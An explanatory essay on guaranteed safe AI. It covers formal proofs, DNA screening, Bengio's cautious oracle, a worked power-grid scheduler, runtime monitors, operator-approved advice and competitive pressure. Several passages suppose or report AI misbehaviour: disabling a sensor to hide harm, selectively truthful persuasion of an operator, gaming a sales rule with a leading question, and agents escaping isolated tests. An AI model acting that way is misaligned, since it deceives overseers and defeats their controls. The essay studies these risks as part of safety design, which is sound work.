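Limits on length and speed have experimental support. The AI in the 2026 study normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, its effect fell by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). It was still very persuasive, about as much as the elite debaters after they had trained against it. The researchers imposed the limit through the AI's instructions, so a model trained to persuade people in 55 words might do better.

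Rules about form work best when they also refer to a recorded fact. For example, a program can check that the chatbot never recommends shares to anyone who has said she will need the money within five years. This would protect some people from a badly timed fall in the market without requiring a general definition of harm. An AI rewarded for selling shares could get round the rule by asking "You won't need this money soon, will you?" The bank can prevent that by fixing the wording of the question, but the more of the conversation it fixes, the more the chatbot resembles an ordinary application form.

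## Can a model cover research into the unknown?

A bank can limit its chatbot to approved answers because its staff already know what customers tend to ask. Researchers, however, look for things nobody knows yet, and a discovery may involve quantities that no existing model contains.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while passing electricity through a glass tube. Suppose an engineer had built a world model of his laboratory a year earlier. She could have included the voltage, the hot glass and the fumes, and perhaps proved that nobody would get an electric shock. She would have left out radiation dose, because no physicist knew that X-rays existed. During 1896, people working with such tubes began to report burns and hair loss.

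Over-approximation helps little with unknown effects. An engineer who is unsure how fast water enters a tank can raise her model's limit on the inflow, but she has to know that there is an inflow. A model built in 1894, the year before X-rays were discovered, could have covered them only by allowing that switching on the tube might do anything to the people in the room. Nobody could then have used the model to prove that it was safe for Röntgen to switch it on.

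### Mathematics as the favourable case

Mathematicians also explore the unknown, but the rules they work under are fully written down. They define new concepts in terms of existing ones, so new concepts don't require new rules. A proof assistant such as Lean can therefore check the proof of a theorem that nobody had imagined when Lean was written. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. That limits what mathematicians can prove, but it doesn't make a checked proof less reliable.

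In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof within about a day. They ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics involved, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dalrymple hoped for this arrangement,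 in which nobody has to understand the search.

Results without a formal proof are much harder to assess. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. It withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

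Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven were relevant and that only one had a formal proof. In late November, experts still had not confirmed OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026).

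Human mathematicians make mistakes too. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, a problem that also affects software proofs. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the October release. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional shape, but its Lean version leaves out that requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Such an omission can matter a great deal, because a proof that some shape has a property doesn't establish that a two-dimensional shape has it.

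A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a Lean theorem about a class of functions in kinetic theory, the mathematics of gases. A human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the zero function, so the theorem was valid but almost trivial.

A formal proof can be valid, and prove the right statement, without supporting the written argument it was meant to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a false proof of it into Lean. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof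 of the theorem. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have thought the original argument was sound.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code proves a weaker version that needs five. The mismatch is probably not fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's.

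Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). Their claim concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so people can still check particular statements. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because Mathlib already contained a formal version, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version.

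Other results take more reading, though far less than the proof itself. For one theorem in probability, a tool picked out 14 definitions and statements for people to check from a network of 227. AI systems could share this work, but they aren't yet reliable. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on 197 pairs of informal and formal statements, 110 of which did not match. The best model judged 83 per cent correctly, while answering "no match" every time would have scored 56 per cent. The reference answers also came mostly from another language model, with a person deciding the uncertain cases. (The researchers had gone looking for mismatches, so 110 out of 197 does not indicate how common they are.)

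A mathematician who suspects a formal statement is wrong can find out by reading the definitions, but in biology the facts needed to judge a specification may not be written down anywhere.

### Lists of dangerous DNA

Companies make DNA to order for research and medicine, and many screen the orders to avoid supplying part of a dangerous virus or toxin. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed going further, with machines that provably can't make certain pathogens.

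A DNA order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so checking it against a list of pathogen sequences is a text-matching problem. The specification might be that the synthesizer never makes DNA containing a long enough match to a listed sequence, and engineers can prove that a short program detects every such match. They would still have to make sure that the synthesizer follows the program's output and that nobody tampers with the list, but these are ordinary engineering problems.

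"Never make anything that could be harmful" is a different kind of specification, because it requires a rule that gives the effects of every sequence. Many sequences are instructions for building a protein, whose effects depend on its shape, the other molecules it meets, and whose body it is in. AI programs now predict the shapes of many proteins well, but shape alone doesn't determine what a protein will do in a living person. Resemblance to a listed sequence is only evidence of danger, because similar sequences can have different effects and very different sequences can have similar effects.

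Laboratories cannot test every possibility either. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible genetic sequences of 300 letters, and biologists have studied only a tiny fraction of them.

In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening programs missed some versions of harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Updated programs caught most of them, but not all. For safety, the team did not make the proteins, so it had to estimate by computer which ones would work. The test of the screening therefore also relied on an incomplete model of what proteins do.

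One could instead allow only sequences that laboratories have already shown to be safe. That might suit a factory that makes the same few medicines every day, but it would stop most research, since biologists often order a new sequence to find out what it does. Screening against a list is still well worth doing because it makes known pathogens harder to obtain, though the proof covers only dangers that somebody has already identified.

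### Acting under several theories

If nobody knows which theory is right, an AI could keep several and act only when all the plausible ones agree that harm is unlikely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what this can guarantee. Each theory starts with a prior probability. After every observation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others.

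Suppose an AI that runs a chemistry laboratory wants to heat a large batch of a new compound, and its owners will accept at most a 2 per cent chance of an explosion. The AI considers two theories, each with a prior of 50 per cent:

- *Stable*: the batch explodes with probability 0.1 per cent. A small test sample shows a rise in pressure 10 per cent of the time.
- *Unstable*: the batch explodes with probability 20 per cent. A test sample shows a rise in pressure 50 per cent of the time.

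The AI tests five small samples and sees no rise in pressure. The probability of this result was 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, under *Stable* and 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent, under *Unstable*. *Unstable* now has a probability of about 5 per cent. If the AI averages the two theories' risk estimates, weighted by each theory's probability, the estimated risk is 1.1 per cent and the experiment goes ahead. But if *Unstable* is true, the risk is 20 per cent.

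Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Their theorem is that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk given by any theory on the shortlist. This holds at every moment, however many observations the AI makes.

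Evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth, and the proof relies on this. Let W be 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. On average, W never rises as evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a share ever reaches 20 times its starting price is at most one in 20, because otherwise people could profit on average by buying it and waiting for that price. So the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls to a twentieth of its prior value is also at most one in 20.

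For the compound, let δ be 5 per cent. Then α has to be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and 0.02 will do.

| Tests with no rise in pressure | Probability of *Unstable* | Average risk | Highest risk on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 3.0% | 20% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Averaging would let the AI go ahead after four tests, but the cautious rule makes it wait for seven. If the owners want 99 per cent confidence instead of 95, it has to wait for ten.

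In a simple simulated game used to test the method, an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds and dies if it receives too large a reward. With a low α, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With a high α, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule gives a better trade-off between safety and reward in practice.

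### When the true theory is missing

The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. The game met this condition because the agent considered all 1,024 possible reward rules, one of which was always correct. Researchers exploring something new don't have a complete list of possible theories.

Suppose the laboratory tested its samples in glass and plans to heat the batch in a steel tank. The compound is stable in glass but has a 90 per cent chance of exploding when heated in steel, and nobody has thought of this third theory. After seven tests, the AI still reports a risk of at most 0.1 per cent. More tests in glass would only make the AI more confident, because *Stable* predicts those results perfectly.

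If someone had put the steel theory on the list, even with a prior of 10 per cent, the AI would have refused to heat the batch. Tests in glass can't make that theory less likely relative to *Stable*, so it would have stayed on the shortlist until somebody tried a tiny sample in steel. The hard part is thinking of the theory, and a formula for weighing theories can't come up with new ones.

American scientists made this kind of mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Theories that shared this assumption could all have predicted a figure near 6 million. Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

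The AI could instead consider a vast range of theories, such as every theory that can be written as a computer program, which would be much more likely to include the true one. But many of those programs fit everything observed so far and predict a disaster tomorrow, so a cautious AI might never act. The true theory would also have a very small prior probability. If that probability were one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005 for 95 per cent confidence, and the AI would need overwhelming evidence against a theory to remove it from the shortlist. Nobody can confirm that α is low enough, because nobody knows which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions.

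They also discuss two theories that ordinary data can't distinguish. One predicts when harm happens, and the other predicts when instruments record it. The two agree as long as the instruments work, so an AI that keeps only the second could disable a sensor and classify that as safe. Keeping both theories and treating any interference with the records as harm may prevent the first such incident.

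### Scientist AI

Bengio wants to use these ideas to build an AI he calls Scientist AI. *AI and World Models* (2026) explains that Scientist AI would form theories about the world and estimate how probable each one is, but would take no actions itself. People could ask it what would happen if another AI carried out a proposed plan, and block the plan if the predicted risk was too high.

This could help with missing theories, because the system would keep generating new ones. It might find that the laboratory had never tested the compound in steel and suggest a small trial, but it would have to do so before the other AI heated the tank. For a hazard as unknown as X-rays were in 1894, there might be no clue until somebody was hurt.

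In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. He has said that the guardrail would need to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. In January 2026 *AI and World Models* still described Scientist AI as a proposal. The 2024 theorem assumes exact probabilities, which require far too much computation for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to estimate them, but the theorem doesn't cover the networks' mistakes. The researchers also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those mistakes.

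### Safe experiments and safe discoveries

Much of what happens in a laboratory doesn't depend on what the research finds. An engineer could prove that an automated laboratory never spends more than £10,000 a month, never heats a sample above 80 degrees without a person's approval, and never opens both doors of an airlock at once. These rules concern money, heaters and doors, which people designed and can measure. Such rules also limit the damage from some surprises. A rule that no batch may exceed one gram would make an unexpected explosion much less dangerous, whatever caused it.

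Such rules don't cover what people later do with a discovery. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators. They didn't burn and were far less poisonous than the chemicals they replaced, so Midgley's experiments could have met any sensible specification for laboratory safety. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. By then, factories had been making them for decades. To predict this damage in 1928, a model would have needed atmospheric chemistry that nobody knew and a forecast of how many refrigerators and spray cans people would buy.

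The same is true of mathematics, even though its proofs are easy to check. Suppose an AI finds a fast way to factorise very large numbers, and Lean verifies a proof that the method always works. Much of the encryption that protects online payments relies on the belief that no such method exists for ordinary computers. Even though the proof was correct, criminals could use the method as soon as somebody published it.

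A laboratory could require its AI to send every result to a review committee before anyone else sees it, and engineers could verify that the software does this. OpenAI has such a committee for its claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, five physicists are holding back the 1,147-page argument until they are convinced it is correct. Judging whether a result is safe to publish would be harder, because reviewers would need to foresee what other people might build with it.

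## How much do partial models and restricted deployment achieve?

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI would model part of the world well and restrict what the AI may do in the rest. This is their response to critics who say the world is too complicated to model. Similarly, a laboratory can send an AI's discoveries to a committee even though nobody can model what people will do with them. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ammann said the framework isn't suited to producing a verifiably safe chatbot. She was excited about uses including verified code, power grids and nuclear plants.

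An invented, much simplified grid can show what each kind of restriction would achieve.

### A town on one power line

A town gets most of its electricity through one long power line, which may carry at most 100 megawatts (MW) without overheating. A local power station can supply up to 60 MW more, and can change its output within seconds. Every five minutes an AI reads the town's demand, D, and sets the station's output, G. The line carries the rest:

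L = D − G

The voltage at people's sockets falls as the line carries more power. Suppose it is 245 − 0.25L volts, where L is the line's load in megawatts, and the legal minimum is 216 volts. At 100 MW the voltage is 220, so keeping L at or below 100 satisfies both the load limit and the voltage limit.

Engineers can measure the line and the station, so they can model both precisely. They model the townspeople's demand much more loosely, assuming only that it never exceeds 150 MW and never rises by more than 8 MW in five minutes.

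The proof works like the one for the water tank. At each reading, the AI sets the station's output so that the line carries no more than 92 MW. It can always do this, because even at a demand of 150 MW the station has to supply only 58 MW. Demand then rises by at most 8 MW before the next reading, so the line never carries more than 100 MW.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this mixture of precise and loose models, but the loose part requires spare generating capacity. The station has to be able to supply 50 MW plus the largest rise in demand the model allows. If demand might rise by 30 MW in five minutes, the town needs an 80 MW station. If it might rise by 100 MW, the station has to be able to supply the whole town, and the line is no longer useful.

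Suppose the AI also sets electricity prices, and makes power cheap from 11 p.m. At exactly 11, timers switch on 2,000 car chargers that draw 7 kW each. Demand jumps by 14 MW, and the line carries up to 106 MW. The 8 MW limit may have fitted years of records, but those records all date from before the town had a cheap rate.

Engineers can sometimes fix this by changing a machine instead of modelling people better. British regulations have required new home chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before responding to a timer or a price. With that delay, about 7 MW of charging would start in each five-minute period, just within the 8 MW limit. However, owners can override the delay.

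Companies that sell electricity are harder to account for. The proof assumes that the station runs when the AI tells it to, but its owner may profit from a shortage. In January 2001, during California's power crisis, a trader at the energy company Enron phoned a power station in Las Vegas and asked its staff to invent a reason to shut down. A model that allowed for this would have to assume that the station could be unavailable at any moment. The town would then need a second station with a different owner, or a way to disconnect customers.

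Ammann acknowledged in the interview that a grid interacts with the rest of the world and that people work on it. She proposed adding uncertainty at the model's boundaries to account for this. This works for the town as long as somebody can say how much uncertainty is enough.

### How wrong can the model be?

Dalrymple and colleagues' correction for model error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, quantifies this. For the town, each of the n steps lasts five minutes. Errors in different steps don't have to be independent, provided that ε still applies after a run of correct steps. But ε has to hold in the worst circumstances, not just on average.

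| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | One day (288 steps) | About five weeks (10,000 steps) | One year (105,120 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 75% | 0.005% | Almost zero |
| 0.0001 | 97% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 0.000001 | 99.97% | 99% | 90% |

These are lower bounds on safety, and actual safety may be much higher. If demand rises by 9 MW while the line is carrying 60 MW, the model is wrong but nothing overheats. The guarantee can't count such cases as safe, so a model that is right 99.99 per cent of the time supports only a 37 per cent guarantee of safety over five weeks.

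To show with 95 per cent confidence that ε is no more than 0.0001, an engineer needs about 30,000 consecutive steps without an error, or 104 days of records. Showing that it is no more than 0.000001 takes three million steps, or more than 28 years. A manufacturer could get equally good evidence about a switch in under two weeks by testing a thousand copies at once. But there is only one town, and over 28 years its people will buy electric cars and replace their boilers, so the early records may no longer describe how they behave. Records from other towns help only if people there behave the same way.

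The calculation also assumes that every step is alike, but people often do the same thing at the same time. When England's World Cup semi-final against West Germany ended on 4 July 1990, electricity demand in Britain jumped by about 2,800 MW. Such jumps are very rare on average but likely at the end of a big match. Grid operators use the television schedule to prepare for them, so a good model would include the schedule.

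The owner of the power station breaks the model's assumptions when doing so is profitable, not at some fixed rate, so it is harder to see what ε would mean for him. A scheduler that relies more heavily on his station may make breaking them profitable more often. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how he will act in the next shortage.

### Permission for an hour at a time

Judging from the table, an obvious remedy is to make n smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues propose permitting an AI to operate only for a limited period. It would then have to be verified again, and if that failed, the system would shut down or move to a safe mode. A shorter period is also easier to verify, because fewer things can happen in it.

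For the town, an hour is 12 steps. With ε at 0.0001, the guarantee for an hour is 99.88 per cent. Over 24 consecutive hours it falls to (0.9999¹²)²⁴, or 97 per cent, the same as for a whole day, so dividing the day into hours does not help by itself. It helps if the verifier uses each break to take in new information, such as a storm warning or a report of a fault at the station, and refuses permission when the model no longer fits.

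Short periods also create a new way to fail. If the station has only enough fuel for three hours at full power, a schedule can keep the line safe from 5 p.m. to 6 p.m. by burning fuel that the town will need at 8 p.m. Every hourly certificate could be valid until an evening hour for which no safe schedule exists. The specification therefore has to cover the state at the end of each period, for instance by requiring that enough fuel remains to get through the night. Setting that requirement means forecasting the night's demand, which brings back part of the long-range problem.

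This can still be worthwhile because the forecast of fuel use can be rough and cautious, while the detailed model of the line only has to be right for an hour. The approach works less well for actions whose effects can't be reversed or expressed as a number. For example, a rule about fuel can't make up for falsely telling the public that the power will stay on.

### Monitors and backup controllers

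Renewing permission every hour doesn't help if the model goes wrong after ten minutes. A runtime monitor checks the model's assumptions continuously and hands control to a simpler backup controller if an assumption fails. Control engineers call a version of this arrangement a simplex architecture.

In the town, the monitor reads the load on the line every second. If the load is too high, the backup controller disconnects one district at a time until the load is low enough. This rule requires no forecast of demand and no assumption about the station's owner. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple describes backup policies in general as performing their task less well but having stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

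This design also avoids a very difficult proof. Ammann concedes in a 2026 thesis that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. Engineers can instead certify the combination of controller, monitor and backup. The AI can then have any complexity, provided the monitor takes over in time.

How early the monitor must react depends on how fast the load rises. Suppose the backup controller needs 30 seconds to disconnect a district, and the 2,000 cars start charging evenly over five minutes. The load then rises by 2.8 MW a minute, or 1.4 MW while the backup controller is acting, so the monitor has to react at 98.6 MW to keep the load from exceeding 100 MW. If all the cars start in the same second, the load jumps from 92 MW to 106 MW and the monitor gives no warning. A power line heats up slowly enough to survive a small overload for a few minutes,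 and this delay between the error and the damage is part of why power lines suit monitors.

Switching everything off isn't always an option. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, and a town that loses its scheduler still needs electricity. The backup controller protects the line by cutting people off, and the proof would still hold if the first district on its list contained a hospital. The people who write the list have to decide whose power matters most, and they may disagree.

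A monitor also checks only assumptions that somebody has written down and can measure. In August 2003 three high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down, although each was carrying less than its rated limit. A monitor that compared the load with the limit would have detected no problem. The alarm software in the local company's control room had also failed earlier that afternoon, and the operators had not realised. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

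Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first fails. If each safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies and the failures are independent, then by Dalrymple and colleagues' reasoning about redundant components, both fail together at most once in a million. But if both rely on the same meter, and faults in that meter cause all their failures, they can fail together up to once in 1,000. An AI's scheduler and its monitor could easily share a meter, a data supplier or a mistaken assumption about the town.

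For many social harms, it isn't clear what the backup controller would do. A monitor might detect that people are panicking after an AI's announcement, but disconnecting the AI won't calm them down. The design works best where a known safe state exists and a machine can reach it quickly.

### Advice that an operator has to accept

A more cautious arrangement, which Ammann's thesis calls certified decision support, gives the AI no direct control. The AI proposes a schedule with a certificate, a small trusted program checks the certificate, and a human operator decides whether to use the schedule.

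Suppose the AI recommends letting the line carry 92 MW this evening, and the operator has never let it carry more than 80. With the certificate, he doesn't have to rely on the AI about voltages or overheating, because the checker has confirmed that part. He only has to judge whether demand might rise by more than 8 MW in five minutes, and he may know something relevant that the model leaves out, such as a concert in the park. If he prefers his own schedule, he can run it through the same checker.

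The difficulty starts if the AI may also argue with the operator. It could truthfully tell him that demand has never risen that fast on a Tuesday, without mentioning that the park has never held a concert on a Tuesday. The certificate covers the schedule but not the AI's messages. Language models have out-argued elite debaters in experiments, and an operator on a night shift is probably easier to convince. *AI and World Models* adds that people instinctively attribute beliefs and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation, so the operator may treat a fluent message as the judgement of an experienced colleague.

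Designers can avoid much of this by removing the conversation. The screen could show the schedule, the predicted load and a fixed list of assumptions, with no text from the AI. They could also avoid training the AI on whether operators accept its advice, since that would reward it for being convincing. The operator would lose helpful explanations, but the AI couldn't argue him out of his doubts about the concert.

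The operator's approval is a separate safeguard only if he thinks about each schedule before approving it. The AI proposes one every five minutes, or 288 a day, and after a month of good ones he may approve the next without reading it. The system would then behave almost exactly as if the AI controlled the station directly, and engineers should verify it on that basis.

An adviser is also harmless only if it cannot act except by giving advice. In 2026, AI agents escaped from tests that their developers believed were isolated and reached live systems, so isolation has to be established like any other claim about the world.

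### Guarantees at a few chosen points

Some proposals need hardly any model of the town. Dalrymple and colleagues list several "low-hanging fruit" that could be useful soon:

- A machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials.
- AI hardware that works only in a certain place, stops after a certain time, or has a switch that lets people slow it down or turn it off remotely.
- Sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, so that a tampered sensor can no longer pass as genuine.

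On the grid, a login check would stop anyone without a valid login from sending commands to a station. A separate electronic relay could disconnect a line carrying more than 110 MW, regardless of any software command. Both guarantees would hold even if people's electricity use changed, for example because they bought electric cars. Because the specifications are short, engineers could use them in thousands of control rooms.

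A proof about part of a system covers only the properties in its specification. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had stolen power company employees' passwords, and they used the companies' own remote-control tools to open the switches. A provably correct password check would still have accepted the stolen passwords. A login that also required a physical key might have kept the attackers out, unless they could trick an employee into using it for them.

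Hardware limits have similar gaps. Disabling a chip doesn't undo the instructions it has already sent. A remote off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem, has the authority to act and is willing to shut down a service that people depend on. These control points are still worth protecting, because many attacks have to pass through them and protecting them doesn't require agreement on a concept as complex as harm.

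### Do restricted systems still need a model of society?

*AI and World Models* argues that an AI's unforeseen effects fall on the social world as much as on the physical one, so a guardrail that predicts only physical effects will miss many of them. The scheduler's cheap rate at 11 p.m. is a small example of a price that changed what 2,000 households did.

The paper questions whether social theories can fill the gap, because their limits are unclear and they are rarely presented as predictions of what people will do. A guardrail could represent this uncertainty with a wide range of possible outcomes, but it would then have to block more actions, including some safe new prices.

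Proponents can answer with the same paper's example of steam locomotives, which were complicated machines but ran on rails, so a safety case could ignore streets, fields and beaches. An AI that may only choose a number between 0 and 60 for the station's output is similarly restricted. Its choice can still affect people, for example through their bills, but a blackout or an overheated line would come through equipment that engineers understand.

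How much partial models and restricted deployment achieve depends on what the AI is allowed to output. A grid scheduler needs a wider model of society once it sets prices, and a much wider one once it writes messages to customers. The company that runs the grid might see each addition as a minor upgrade. If it doesn't verify the system again each time, it may go on citing a certificate that covers only an earlier version.

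### Harm from the domains left out

Even perfect control of the town's scheduler would not restrict any other AI. A different system could phone the operator, imitate his manager's voice and tell him to disconnect the line. It could also cause harm unrelated to electricity, by helping somebody make a virus or win an election through fraud. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out this gap between where guarantees are feasible and where people most need them.

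Dalrymple's answer in his 2024 thesis was that systems with guarantees should behave well themselves and, in time, also defend humanity against rogue AIs, well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, described an "oil spot strategy" in the same podcast. Engineers would begin with software and physical infrastructure, where models are easiest to build, and expand to other domains as AI made modelling easier.

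How much it helps to protect part of a system depends on whether an attacker needs that part. If he can cause a blackout in ten equally easy ways and engineers block nine, he will use the tenth, so the town is hardly safer. But if all ten end with a command to the same switch, one good guarantee at the switch stops them all. Power grids have many such bottlenecks, but persuasion has hardly any because people can hear a false rumour from anyone.

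The strategy also assumes that formal modeling can keep expanding into new domains. Goldhaber was unsure how far it could go, and hoped that better tools would make it possible to experiment in "messier areas" of human interaction. Nobody has shown that progress on switches and software makes a model of elections easier to build. Until somebody does, other safeguards have to cover the remaining domains. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and recommend several layers of protection and a portfolio of methods that includes ordinary testing.

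### Can restricted AI compete?

An AI company that accepts these restrictions might lose customers to a rival that doesn't. On the grid, the cost is modest. Suppose power from the line is £40 per megawatt-hour cheaper than power from the station, and the line is at its limit for 1,000 hours a year. The 8 MW margin then costs 8 × 1,000 × £40, or £320,000 a year. Most towns would pay that to avoid a blackout. Ammann argued in the podcast that many businesses hesitate to use AI because it isn't reliable enough, so a guarantee could be a selling point.

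Restrictions cost a company far more when they rule out the product it sells. A company that sells a general assistant can't replace that income by scheduling power stations. Dalrymple's thesis deals with this by making assumptions about what restricted AI would have to do: provide more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI, and make unconstrained AI safe to release in less than 15 years. The assumptions are part of a simplified model, and nobody has measured either quantity.

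In the model, two developers each decide whether to restrict their AI. A restricted AI earns a share s of the full value for T years, and the full value after that. Future income counts for less, at a discount rate of 5.33 per cent a year. With γ = 1/1.0533, the restricted path is worth this fraction of the unrestricted one:

α = s(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

For a successful programme, Dalrymple uses a wait of T = 10 years and a share of s = 16.9 per cent, which gives an α of about 66 per cent. His chart shows s as 20 per cent, so the figure is rough. Most of the 66 per cent comes from the years after the restrictions end. If restricted AI earned nothing for ten years, α would still be 59 per cent. With a share of 5 per cent and a wait of 15 years, it is 49 per cent. α therefore depends much more on the length of the wait than on the share.

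Whether a developer accepts the restrictions also depends on how dangerous it thinks unconstrained AI is. Suppose it believes unconstrained AI carries a 50 per cent chance of an accident that destroys all the value, and restricted AI carries no such risk. If its rival holds back, racing is worth about 0.5 on average and holding back is worth 0.66, so it holds back. If it expects the rival to race, it races too, because it would probably lose by waiting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but each side will cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same.

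The 50 per cent comes from a rule for representing minimal confidence, not from evidence. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 20 per cent values racing at 0.8, so it races even if its rival holds back. With α at 66 per cent, the developer's choice changes at an accident risk of 34 per cent. The companies most eager to race may well be the ones that consider an accident least likely.

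Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates could partly make up for the missing trust. Rivals could check each other's guarantees without relying on each other's word, much as countries have verified nuclear treaties. But a certificate covers only the system that its owner chooses to present. Even if it shows that the town's scheduler obeys its limits, the same company could be running an unrestricted AI in another building. To rule that out, a rival would need inspections, reports from insiders or a way to track the chips that such an AI requires.
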